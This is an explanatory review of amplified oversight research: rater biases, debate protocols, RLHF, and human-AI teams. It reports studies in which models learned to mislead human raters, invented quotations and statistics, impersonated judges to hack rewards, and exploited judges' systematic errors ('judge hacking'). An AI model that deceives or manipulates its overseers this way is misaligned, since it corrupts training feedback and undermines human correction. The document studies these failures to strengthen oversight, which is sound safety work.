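# Human Judge Biases and Human-AI Complementarity in Amplified Oversight

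## What does amplified oversight ask of human judges, and why do their errors matter?

Amplified oversight, which many researchers call scalable oversight, is the use of AI to help people judge AI outputs that they could not judge well alone. It is needed because developers train language models by having people compare or score answers, which pushes the models towards answers that people approve of. This works less well when people struggle to recognise a good answer, either because it runs to thousands of lines of code or because it requires expertise they lack. An AI assistant can do part of the checking by searching for errors or arguing the other side, but in most proposals a person still gives the verdict. People make errors, and some of these errors go in the same direction across people, so a model rewarded for approval can learn to produce whatever triggers them.

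### From ratings to rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare a model's outputs and mark which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then adjust the first model so that its outputs get high predicted ratings. Raters don't have to write good answers, which would be slower and costlier, but they do have to tell good answers from bad ones. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) starts from the concern that this ability may fail as models surpass the people supervising them.

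At Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, define what amplified oversight should achieve. It takes one input to a superhuman AI and the output that came back, and aims for human feedback as good as that person could give if they:

1. understood every reason behind the system's output, and
2. could reflect on the decision for as long as they liked.

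Their example is an AI that writes legal contracts. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that a contract of several thousand pages does what the client wanted, so labeling that one output would be too expensive to be practical. A second AI, trained to find flaws, could point to a few lines, and a person could then decide fairly quickly whether those lines really are a flaw.

Critique is the simpler of the two main forms of help. In one of the studies that Shah and colleagues cite, raters with an AI critic caught more bugs in model-written code than raters without one. But a rater may be unable to tell whether the critique is accurate. Another AI could criticise the critique, and extending this idea leads to debate, in which two copies of an AI attack each other's answers and a human judge picks the winner. If one copy gives an answer that does not reflect the best of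 its knowledge, the other can win by exposing this. The judge follows only one of an enormous number of possible lines of argument, while a debater has to allow for all of them to play well. Debate depends on lies being harder to hide than to refute, and whether they are remains an open research question.

Critique and debate both serve the first condition because they reveal the AI's reasons. Neither allows the judge unlimited reflection, so a tired lawyer can still misjudge the five lines flagged for her.

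### The biases on DeepMind's list

Shah and colleagues describe cognitive biases as influences that can lead people to decisions they would not endorse on deeper reflection. A biased judge therefore fails the second condition. The biases they list from the psychological literature are primacy and recency effects (giving too much weight to what comes first or last), egocentric bias, self-enhancement bias, acquiescence bias (a tendency to agree), risk-aversion and myopia. They add that the categories overlap, the list is incomplete, and new biases may start to matter as the rating task gets harder.

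Reward models tend to score longer answers higher even when they are no better. Raters may be rewarding informativeness, which often goes with length, while the reward model learns to favor length itself. Raters may also prefer longer answers, or they may assume that longer is better because they cannot follow the content, are tired, or do not much care. If raters were rewarding informativeness, better modelling might be enough to fix the problem, because their ratings were right and the reward model learned the wrong feature. In the other cases, the ratings themselves are flawed.

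Egocentric bias might contribute to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. It might lead raters to endorse answers that match their own beliefs, and a reward model that learns from those endorsements will then give higher scores to answers that agree with the user.

Shah and colleagues draw these biases from psychology and report no experiment that tried to exploit them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) have since run one, reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, in which the verdicts of 369 people moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side using rhetoric that targeted biases. In a workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues state without hedging that such biases distort the feedback behind production systems. They name anchoring, where an early figure pulls later estimates towards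 it, and satisficing, where people stop at the first acceptable option. They also acknowledge that researchers have rarely applied this literature to judgements of open-ended text, which make up most of the judgements raters produce.

Shah and colleagues warn that AI assistance can also create a problem: if the assistant gives the rater an answer with a persuasive explanation, the rater might always defer to it and so contribute nothing. They want designs that draw on the complementary strengths of humans and AI, so that the two together judge better than either would alone. One approach is to have AI assist the rater. Another is hybridisation, which collects human and AI ratings independently and combines them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that such a combination beat either source alone at fact-checking. Shah and colleagues ask researchers to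 emphasise complementarity in future work, though they plan to put most of their own effort into debate.

### Why more raters do not help

An invented example shows why a shared bias does more damage than carelessness. Suppose that every rating follows this rule:

rating = quality + b × extra length + noise

Noise is random error that averages out to zero, and b is the credit raters give for each unit of padding. Suppose b = 1. Answer A has quality 7 and no padding, so its average rating is 7. Answer B is worse, with quality 5, but its 3 units of padding raise its average rating to 8.

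If the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 2, a single rater who scores both answers will correctly put A ahead about 36 times in 100. Averaging the scores of a hundred raters cuts the noise to a tenth but leaves the raters' shared error unchanged, so the panel wrongly puts B ahead more than 999 times in 1,000.

Training then reinforces the error. A reward model fitted to these ratings rewards a unit of length as much as a unit of quality, and padding is usually easier to produce. The model being trained can learn to pad without any theory of human psychology, because optimisation tries outputs of many lengths and reinforces the ones that score well. Nothing in the data signals the error, since the raters agree with one another. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the same concern about plans to hand alignment research to AI agents, because on tasks that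 are hard to supervise, human approval does not indicate correctness and systematic errors can go undetected.

### Two remedies for a known bias

Shah and colleagues briefly propose two remedies for bias. Developers can try to avoid situations where it is extreme, or they can correct for it by "inverting" a model of human behaviour.

In the invented example, avoidance could mean showing raters only pairs of answers of equal length. The term b × extra length is then the same for both answers and cancels, so the comparison depends on quality whatever the value of b. This works without measuring the bias, but someone has to know that the bias concerns length. The method cannot be used against a bias that no one has identified. The model's outputs also drift during training towards whatever raters overvalue, so comparisons that avoid bias at the start may not avoid it later.

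To invert a model of human behaviour, we write down how people turn their real preferences into ratings, then work backwards from the ratings to the preferences. In the example, this means subtracting b × extra length from each rating. If we add an answer C with quality 8 and 3 units of extra length, the right order is C, A, B.

| Answer | Quality | Extra length | Average rating | Corrected, b = 1 | Corrected, b = 0.2 | Corrected, b = 2 |
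|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 11 | 8 | 10.4 | 5 |

With the true value of b, which is 1, the correction recovers each answer's quality. A guess of 0.2 still wrongly ranks B above A, and a guess of 2 puts C, the best answer, below A. Any guess between 1/3 and 4/3 gets the order right, so the correction tolerates some error. But it can't determine b from the ratings, because B's average of 8 fits a quality of 5 with a bias of 1 just as well as a quality of 8 with no bias.

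### What behaviour cannot reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R). For any behaviour π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function, because a planner can produce π regardless of the reward. Watching the person for longer does not help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows π perfectly.

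Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out such absurd planners either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the planner and the reward function, and some of the absurd explanations are among the simplest by that measure. In one, a person wants nothing and just behaves as they do. In another, a person's every action is exactly what they wanted. If a planner p and reward function R fit the behaviour, so do −p and −R, where −p does with any reward what p does with its negative. The two minus signs cancel, and the program is barely longer. Applied to raters, this would describe people who prefer bad answers but consistently pick good ones by mistake. These results assume a programming language in which a few basic operations are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, from an informal argument, that any sensible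 account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones.

A usable model of bias would have to contain a lot of detail. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for various goods. Correcting for this anchoring effect requires knowing its size, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and roughly how it varies between individuals.

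Their solution is to add "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what people plausibly want and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone cannot supply. People constantly make such assumptions about each other. Needing them is less of a problem for a rating pipeline than it sounds, because a developer can ask experts to grade a sample of answers with great care, treat their grades as the true quality, and calculate b from the difference. This assumes that the experts are right, which is reasonable for a ten-line program but much less so for the contract of several thousand pages, the sort of case amplified oversight exists for.

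Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tried out a correction in training. RLHF usually assumes that a rater prefers output x to output y with probability

logistic(β × (r(x) − r(y)))

where r is the reward and the logistic function turns any number into a probability. The parameter β expresses how reliably raters pick the output with the higher reward; at zero they might as well toss a coin. Developers normally fix one β for all comparisons, which treats every mistake as noise. Horter and colleagues let it vary. An AI judge estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the comparison then gets β = logistic(k × (θ − D)), where θ sets the threshold for suspicion and k the sharpness of the cut-off. A suspect comparison ends up with a β near zero and barely moves the reward model. Nobody needs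 a value for b under this scheme, because it mutes the votes for B and subtracts nothing from them.

The biased raters in the experiment were simulated. The researchers took a dataset of nearly 30,000 questions that target known biases, paired a sound answer with a biased one for each, and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. After training on these labels with a fixed β, the model gave the sound answer about 1.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training. Training with the varying β raised the figure to 67.6%. When biased labels outnumbered sound ones five to one, that figure fell to 53.5%, which was still higher than before training.

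The gain depended heavily on whether the AI judge could recognise the bias. On the 21 types of bias where the judge was more than 85% accurate, the varying β improved on the fixed one by over 80 percentage points. On four types where the judge did little better than guess, the gain was at most one point. For each type of bias, the researchers also used 20 annotated examples to check whether the judge's verdicts were reversed and needed flipping. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it was easy to make because every question had an answer key. The experiment is good evidence that developers can correct for biases that psychologists have catalogued and an AI can spot. It provides little evidence about real raters, or about biases that the AI judge shares with them. Horter and colleagues also acknowledge a risk of paternalism when an AI discounts people's stated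 preferences. They respond that they intervene only where long-running psychological research has found people choosing less rationally.

### Why keep people at all

Shah and colleagues keep people involved so that human values continue to govern the result, even though a developer might prefer to use AI raters alone if human ratings need this much repair. They leave open how people should be involved. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, some of the same researchers, defended the idea in the discussion under a forum post about their work. They argued that humans have to hold a value for it to be a human value, so an AI's action is by definition out of line with human values if nobody would endorse it even under the best conditions for judging.

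A commenter objected that people's answers don't directly reveal some underlying truth, since they vary with context and people sometimes disagree with their own earlier answers when asked about them. Bridgers and colleagues granted that people can misreport their own values, for instance under time pressure, and narrowed their claim to say that humans are the source of information about human values, however hard that information may be to elicit. The commenter accepted this narrower claim. Bridgers and colleagues suggested eliciting the information better through deliberation, incentives for careful thought, and AI help against bias. People might debate a series of questions, an AI would draft a set of principles from their answers, and the people would criticise the draft while the AI challenged criticisms that contradicted each other.

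The commenter still doubted that a single scale of "accuracy" makes sense when people's conclusions shift with what they have read and how someone frames the argument. The commenter thought that it would be better to learn a notion of human values that is robust to such inconsistency, and that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what a committee of humans would say without convening it. Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know the prediction was right without consulting people.

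They have the stronger case on that last point. A notion of values that is robust to inconsistency needs a rule for deciding which inconsistencies are mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that no amount of behavioural data will provide one. But the argument from definition gives people authority only over whether an outcome is desirable, not over questions such as whether a clause is enforceable or a program runs. On those questions, people are worth including only if they catch errors that AI raters miss.

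### Open questions about human supervision

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision in *AI alignment is a human problem*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). People's judgement is biased and shifts with context. Their values differ and are often disputed. They have limited attention and can review only so many cases. They have a limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and they cannot verify work beyond their expertise. Critique and debate most directly address the limits on attention and expertise, as the contract example suggests. They help much less with contested values, where two judges can disagree without either being wrong.

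AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda treats systematic human error as a problem of mechanism design. The raters know less than the model, but the quality of its outputs is knowable in principle, and the task is to design a rating process so that training still produces good outputs. Several of the agenda's eight questions concern ways of combining people, including whether to give confident ratings more weight, whether pooling many raters helps, and whether raters should talk before they rate. In the invented example, pooling alone would leave b unchanged. Weighting by confidence would help only if raters felt less sure when length was swaying them. Discussion looks more promising because one rater who notices the padding can tell the others, although a persuasive rater could also spread the mistake.

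AISI also asks whether giving raters more time to reflect is worth collecting less training data, and whether raters judge better when they can question the model. It asks whether AI models show surface signs of trustworthiness, like the tone and confidence that laypeople use to judge human experts. Such signs may be unreliable under RLHF, because training will teach a model to produce any sign that raters reward. AISI mentions interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, as a possible place to look for other signs. The remaining questions are whether raters ignore weaker AI assistants or follow them uncritically, and whether people can tell which of two copies of a strong model is right when one tries to find flaws in the other's argument.

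## Can a strong AI win by exploiting its judges' errors?

Ordinary RLHF, which involves no debate, is the simplest case of this danger. A model trained for approval can earn it by being right more often or by making its mistakes harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much training encourages models to make their mistakes harder to spot.

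The researchers used RLHF to train small language models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long story by picking one of two answers and arguing for it. In the other, it wrote a program. For the reading task, the reward came from a model trained either on people's ratings of similar arguments or on general chatbot preferences. For the programming task, any program that passed the two simplest tests was rewarded, to imitate the checks of a hurried tester. Then 35 freelancers judged answers and 10 computing and engineering students judged programs, without knowing whether each output came from before or after RLHF. The judges had three minutes per answer and ten per program, and they were paid more for correct verdicts.

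RLHF barely improved correctness, but raters' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. Wen and colleagues also measured how often raters accepted wrong answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On reading questions, acceptance rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the specialised reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general one. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained reading model invented more convincing quotations and statistics. The programming model wrote tangled code, so raters relied on a few tests of their own, which faulty programs often passed.

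In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that the reading task had left the model little to learn except how to mislead. The reward model never saw the story, and the model in training saw so little of it that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. They gave both models the full text, switched to a newer base model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no reward hacking, in which reward rises while correctness falls. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. For the programming task, where the training code truncated roughly a third of the prompts, they would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the effect.

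In a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check a long text. This setup reasonably represents oversight of an AI that knows more than its supervisor. But their model usually also lacked the information to answer correctly, whereas the worry about superhuman AI is that it will know the truth and gain by hiding it. The experiment still shows that people accept many more wrong answers from a model optimised to sound right, but it provides little evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model.

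### Why a lie should be harder to defend

Nobody argued against the model in that experiment. Debate adds an opponent who gains by exposing mistakes. Its proponents expect this to favor the truth, because a liar has to keep a false claim consistent with everything the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to find only one contradiction.

The argument is clearest in recursive debate, where the debaters keep splitting a disputed claim into smaller ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes splitting a computation of T steps into two sub-questions at each level, to a depth of log T, which is about 20 levels for a million steps. If one debater lies about the result, at least one half of the computation must contain an error. The honest debater points to that half, then to the faulty half of that, and so on until a single step remains. The judge can easily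 check that step, even though the whole computation was too long to check.

This only works if the judge gets that step right. Suppose a judge is wrong about just one step in 100,000, but always about the same steps. Random checks would almost never reveal the problem. Yet a computation of a million steps would contain about ten that the judge gets wrong, and a debater who knew where they were could try to place its lie in one, a strategy called judge hacking. The honest opponent would correctly lead the judge to the false step, and the judge would approve it. As Carro, Mester and colleagues explain in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata showed in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. They called for solutions and argued that diverse juries might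 help.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes changing the rules of debate so that the debater attacking a claim can alter some of the judge's answers. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that no one knows which ones. The change is meant to let a claim win only if its support survives a few wrong answers. True claims that depend on one crucial answer would presumably lose too, and someone would have to estimate ε for real people.

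### Rhetoric in detective stories

Liu and colleagues tested whether rhetoric can sway human judges even when both sides get to speak. They used four detective stories with known solutions. In each, one AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, chosen because readers often thought that person guilty. The debaters presented favorable facts, made their accusations, and then rebutted each other.

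Each story had one plain debate and 16 manipulated ones, making 68 in all. The manipulations were:

- anchoring, which relies on the pull of early information;
- logical fallacies, such as false dilemmas;
- professional-sounding jargon; and
- verbosity.

Liu and colleagues applied each manipulation sometimes to the side accusing the culprit and sometimes to the other side, so they could separate its effect from that of being right. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate, with a small bonus for naming the culprit. The analysis used the model

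P(judge picks side A) = logistic(α + βX)

where X is 1 if side A used the manipulation, −1 if side B did, and 0 if neither did. The reported shift of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) is half the difference between X = 1 and X = −1. Moving the manipulation from one side to the other therefore changed the vote by about 17 points. The estimates for individual manipulations ran from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant alone, and the study had too few judges per manipulation to say whether they differ.

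Speaking order seemed to matter more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so the first speaker won 63% of debates when it was right and 59% when it was wrong. Liu and colleagues kept the order fixed within each story, so these figures compare two stories with two others, and one pair may have been easier. But if the two groups were about the same size, overall accuracy was only about 52%, so being right gave a debater little advantage.

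Recognising the manipulation might protect judges. The 88 participants who correctly named the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, participants were asked to name the side after giving their verdict, and those who had just rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

The 8.6-point result is an estimate for rhetoric selected because it worked, at least on AI judges. Six AI models judged every debate beforehand, and the researchers kept a manipulated version only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The result is therefore a poor guide to the effect of average rhetoric. However, training an AI would also select for rhetoric that works, and would do so using the actual judge.

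The more serious feature is that when the researchers rewrote one side's speeches, they left the other side's unchanged from the plain debate, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy, translate the jargon or complain about the padding. Debate is supposed to work through such replies. The study therefore shows that judges are vulnerable to unchallenged rhetoric, but not that the rhetoric would beat an opponent who could answer it. The verbose side also received an extra supporting reason, so judges who favored it may have been responding partly to substance.

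### Do debates correct mistaken judges?

Carro and colleagues found more encouraging results in debates without planted rhetoric. Their participants chose between a true and a false statement about a technology that few laypeople know well. One choice was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded exploratory research into them. The participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In the consultancy condition, a single copy argued for one statement, true or false, while the judge asked it questions. The experiments produced 507 human decisions, some of which Carro and colleagues also pooled into votes.

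| Condition | Correct before | Correct after debate or consultancy | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
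| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

The debate group's rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% was significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028), while consultancy increased people's confidence without improving their accuracy. But the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and below the 50% expected from chance. If the debates had taught people nothing and everyone had guessed again, accuracy would have risen to about 50%, which would account for nearly nine of the 16 points. People don't usually guess afresh, so this probably overstates how much of the gain the low start explains.

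The two groups that later held discussions read the same kind of debate and also started near 50%, so their results can be used to check this one. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, and neither gain was statistically significant. The average gain is between 7 and 8 points, about the same as the difference between 50% and 57.6%. A benefit of roughly half the headline figure therefore seems more likely. With about 100 people per condition, the standard error on 57.6% is around five points, so even the final accuracy isn't clearly better than chance.

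Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics so that participants would have only weak beliefs to overcome. They contrast this with *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which used claims about COVID-19 and climate change and compared judges who held mainstream views with sceptics. Debate improved human accuracy in that study too, but by less than in the newer one, though the newer study's judges also started with lower accuracy. Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern within their own sample. People with less initial confidence gained about four points more than confident ones, but this difference could easily be due to chance. If the pattern is real, debate helps least when a judge is confident and wrong.

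### When a jury helps

Panel voting gave the highest accuracy in the study, but Carro and colleagues formed the panels by pooling verdicts people had already given. The panels started below 50%. Discussion after the debate added almost nothing.

Majority voting cancels errors that differ from judge to judge, but not errors the judges share, as the padded answers showed earlier. If judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%. If a trick leaves each judge with a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of seven only 29%, even if the votes are independent. A shift of the size that Liu and colleagues measured would lower a judge's accuracy from 55% to about 46%, at which point adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right.

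Carro and colleagues' panels of AI judges fit this account. The researchers instructed each judge to start with a true or a false belief about the topic. When the panel was seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 50.9% before discussion to 48.1% after, a drop that chance could explain. When the seven judges came from a mix of models and had different personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In the identical panels, outnumbered judges gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The design can't separate the effect of mixing models from that of mixing personas. Increasing panels from three judges to seven brought no reliable improvement.

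The members of a human jury would need to differ in which tricks fool them. Differences in age or profession may or may not provide that. Carro and colleagues also acknowledge that their debaters argued for assigned statements, so the experiment provides little evidence about a debater that searches for whatever claim a particular jury will wrongly accept.

### Training debaters against a judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a debater to win in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which neither Liu and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues did. RLAIF is RLHF with AI feedback in place of human feedback. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to play both Alice, who solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as judge. It read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's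 final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, r, and Bob's was 1 − r. The judge stayed fixed during training, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure the results. In the baseline, Alice trained without Bob.

Without Bob, Alice learned to hack the judge by inserting text in which she pretended to be the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, she did this in about 90% of her solutions. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob present, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

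That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the two-point gain less important than the stability, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

Debate alone did not prevent the AI from exploiting its judge. In early runs, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, because the judge favored verbosity. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think that hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training without such limits. Capping length is a form of avoidance, which works only against a known bias. They could have noticed this bias without an answer key, since Bob was winning almost every problem. An exploit that helped both sides equally would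 be harder to see. The cap also prevents Bob from explaining a subtle error at length.

When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fifty words, Bob fabricated quotations from Alice's solution and the judge was easily swayed. Giving Alice a rebuttal restored much of the lost accuracy. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. A key difference, they say, is that the model in that experiment could already solve most of its problems before training. They think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model artificially by limiting how long it could reason.

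Kenton and colleagues' experiment shows that an opponent can keep a fallible judge useful even when training pushes the AI to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Neither human study tested this. How far the result applies to people is much less certain. The AI judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself, whereas a person overseeing a superhuman system might be able to solve none. The AI judge also shared much of its design and training data with the debaters, so its blind spots may differ from people's. A person would probably notice a solution that impersonates the judge, but might be more susceptible to flattery or fatigue. The problems were also mathematical and had definite answers, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive falsehoods to be harder to detect on questions that call for subjective judgement. They add that developers may use each generation of models to judge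 the next, in which case an AI judge is the realistic choice.

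## Can humans and AI raters together judge better than either alone?

An AI judge makes mistakes, and a person might catch some of them. The same person will also sometimes overrule the AI when it is right. Suppose the AI is right on a share a of items. If the person fixes a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones, the two together have an accuracy of

a + (1 − a) × f − a × s

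The person improves on the AI's accuracy, a, only if they fix wrong answers at more than a / (1 − a) times the rate at which they spoil right ones. That ratio is three when the AI is right 75% of the time, nine at 90% and 99 at 99%. A person whose judgement stays the same therefore becomes less useful as the AI improves, unless their input is limited to items where the AI is likely to be wrong.

### The record of human-AI teams

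In most published experiments, people and AI together have not done better than the better of the two alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare studies that used different measures, the paper used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), although they did much better than people alone (g = 0.64).

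The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). One research group used the same setup for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. Working with the AI raised people's accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews from 55% to 69%, still below the AI's own 73%. It raised their accuracy at classifying images of birds from 81% to 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

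This is discouraging for oversight, where the worry is that the AI will outperform the human. Rating is also a decision task, and decision tasks had an average effect of −0.27. Creation tasks averaged 0.19, though that figure could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference. But in more than 95% of the combinations, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so the meta-analysis is evidence about rater assistance and hardly bears on hybridisation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports that statistical combinations of independent human and AI judgements have a much better record.

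Berger and colleagues also think that the experiments gave people little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. Only 10 of the 74 studies in the meta-analysis had conditions in which participants were told the right answer after each case. When people saw AI explanations, the average effect was −0.31 without this feedback and 0.30 with it, though the interval around the second estimate includes zero. No study had deliberately varied the feedback, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Feedback also requires someone to know the right answer. Developers could train raters on solved cases, but the lessons might not carry over to outputs nobody can check.

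In an early attempt at rater assistance on real training data, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors planted subtle bugs in the code so that the researchers knew which errors there were to find. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

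The researchers then let reviewers edit CriticGPT's critiques of code with bugs that raters had found during normal work. These reviews were more thorough than those of unaided people, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. People deleted the AI's comments more often than they wrote new ones, and the edited reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. An AI critic working alone could reduce its false alarms only by missing more real bugs, so the human-AI teams offered a better trade-off. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether better reviews lead to a better model after training. They warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones.

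### Sending the doubtful cases to people

In the fact-checking experiment mentioned earlier, Jain and colleagues used human judgments only where the AI was unsure. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses to real users was accurate. Trained fact-checkers supplied the reference answers.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Jain and colleagues had trained to check facts in steps. It broke each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out verbatim quotations, explained whether each claim was accurate, and gave an overall verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33 per sentence on average. The most common verdict was the AI's rating, and the share of outputs that agreed with it was the AI's confidence. Since the verdict was always "accurate" or "inaccurate", confidence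 ranged from 0.5 to 1.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided crowdworkers. (An appendix to the paper gives 84.7% for the same first round of human ratings, which is still below the AI.) The researchers then replaced the AI's verdict with the human majority wherever the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. This applied to 280 sentences, on which people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The gain over the whole set was therefore

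280 / 1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

which raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.012) but amounts to about 30 sentences. It may also be slightly flattering, because the researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they measured the gain.

Routing by confidence only works if the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy and people make different errors from the AI. Here the AI was right on 60.5% of the 280 sentences it was unsure about and, by subtraction, on about 92% of the others. To avoid lowering accuracy on the full set, people would have had to fix the AI's errors at seven times the rate at which they overturned its correct verdicts. On those 280, a ratio of about 1.5 was enough.

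Even in this favorable case, the AI was confident in more than half of its errors (about 125 of 236), so no person saw them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on eight other datasets, where neither condition held well and the gain was 0.4 points.

### Which help leads raters astray

Those first ratings came from people without AI help. Jain and colleagues next gave separate groups of about 70 crowdworkers different parts of the AI's fact-checking report. Bridgers (2024) explained in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project, that a rise in overall accuracy can hide over-reliance, in which raters do worse when the AI is wrong than they would have done alone. Over-reliance shows up only if the results are split by whether the AI was right, so a rise in overall accuracy would not have been enough to show that the help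 was safe.

The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 doubtful sentences.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
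| Two such reports for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

The figure of 45% follows from the other two in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did far better when the AI was right and far worse when it was wrong, so the overall gain was small and could be due to chance. Adding the AI's confidence did not prevent this, even though that confidence was 62% or lower on each of these sentences and raters had read warnings that the report could be misleading. Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw only a verdict and a confidence score. A verdict alone did less harm, and its effect was not statistically significant. Raters seem to over-rely on the AI when it gives a conclusion together with something that makes it look well founded. They still did so when offered a bonus for accurate ratings.

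Raters who saw only search results and quotations had to draw the conclusion themselves. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may have helped even where the AI reasoned badly from them. Raters also took longer when they had evidence, but extra time can't be the whole explanation, because they took longest with search results alone and gained almost nothing.

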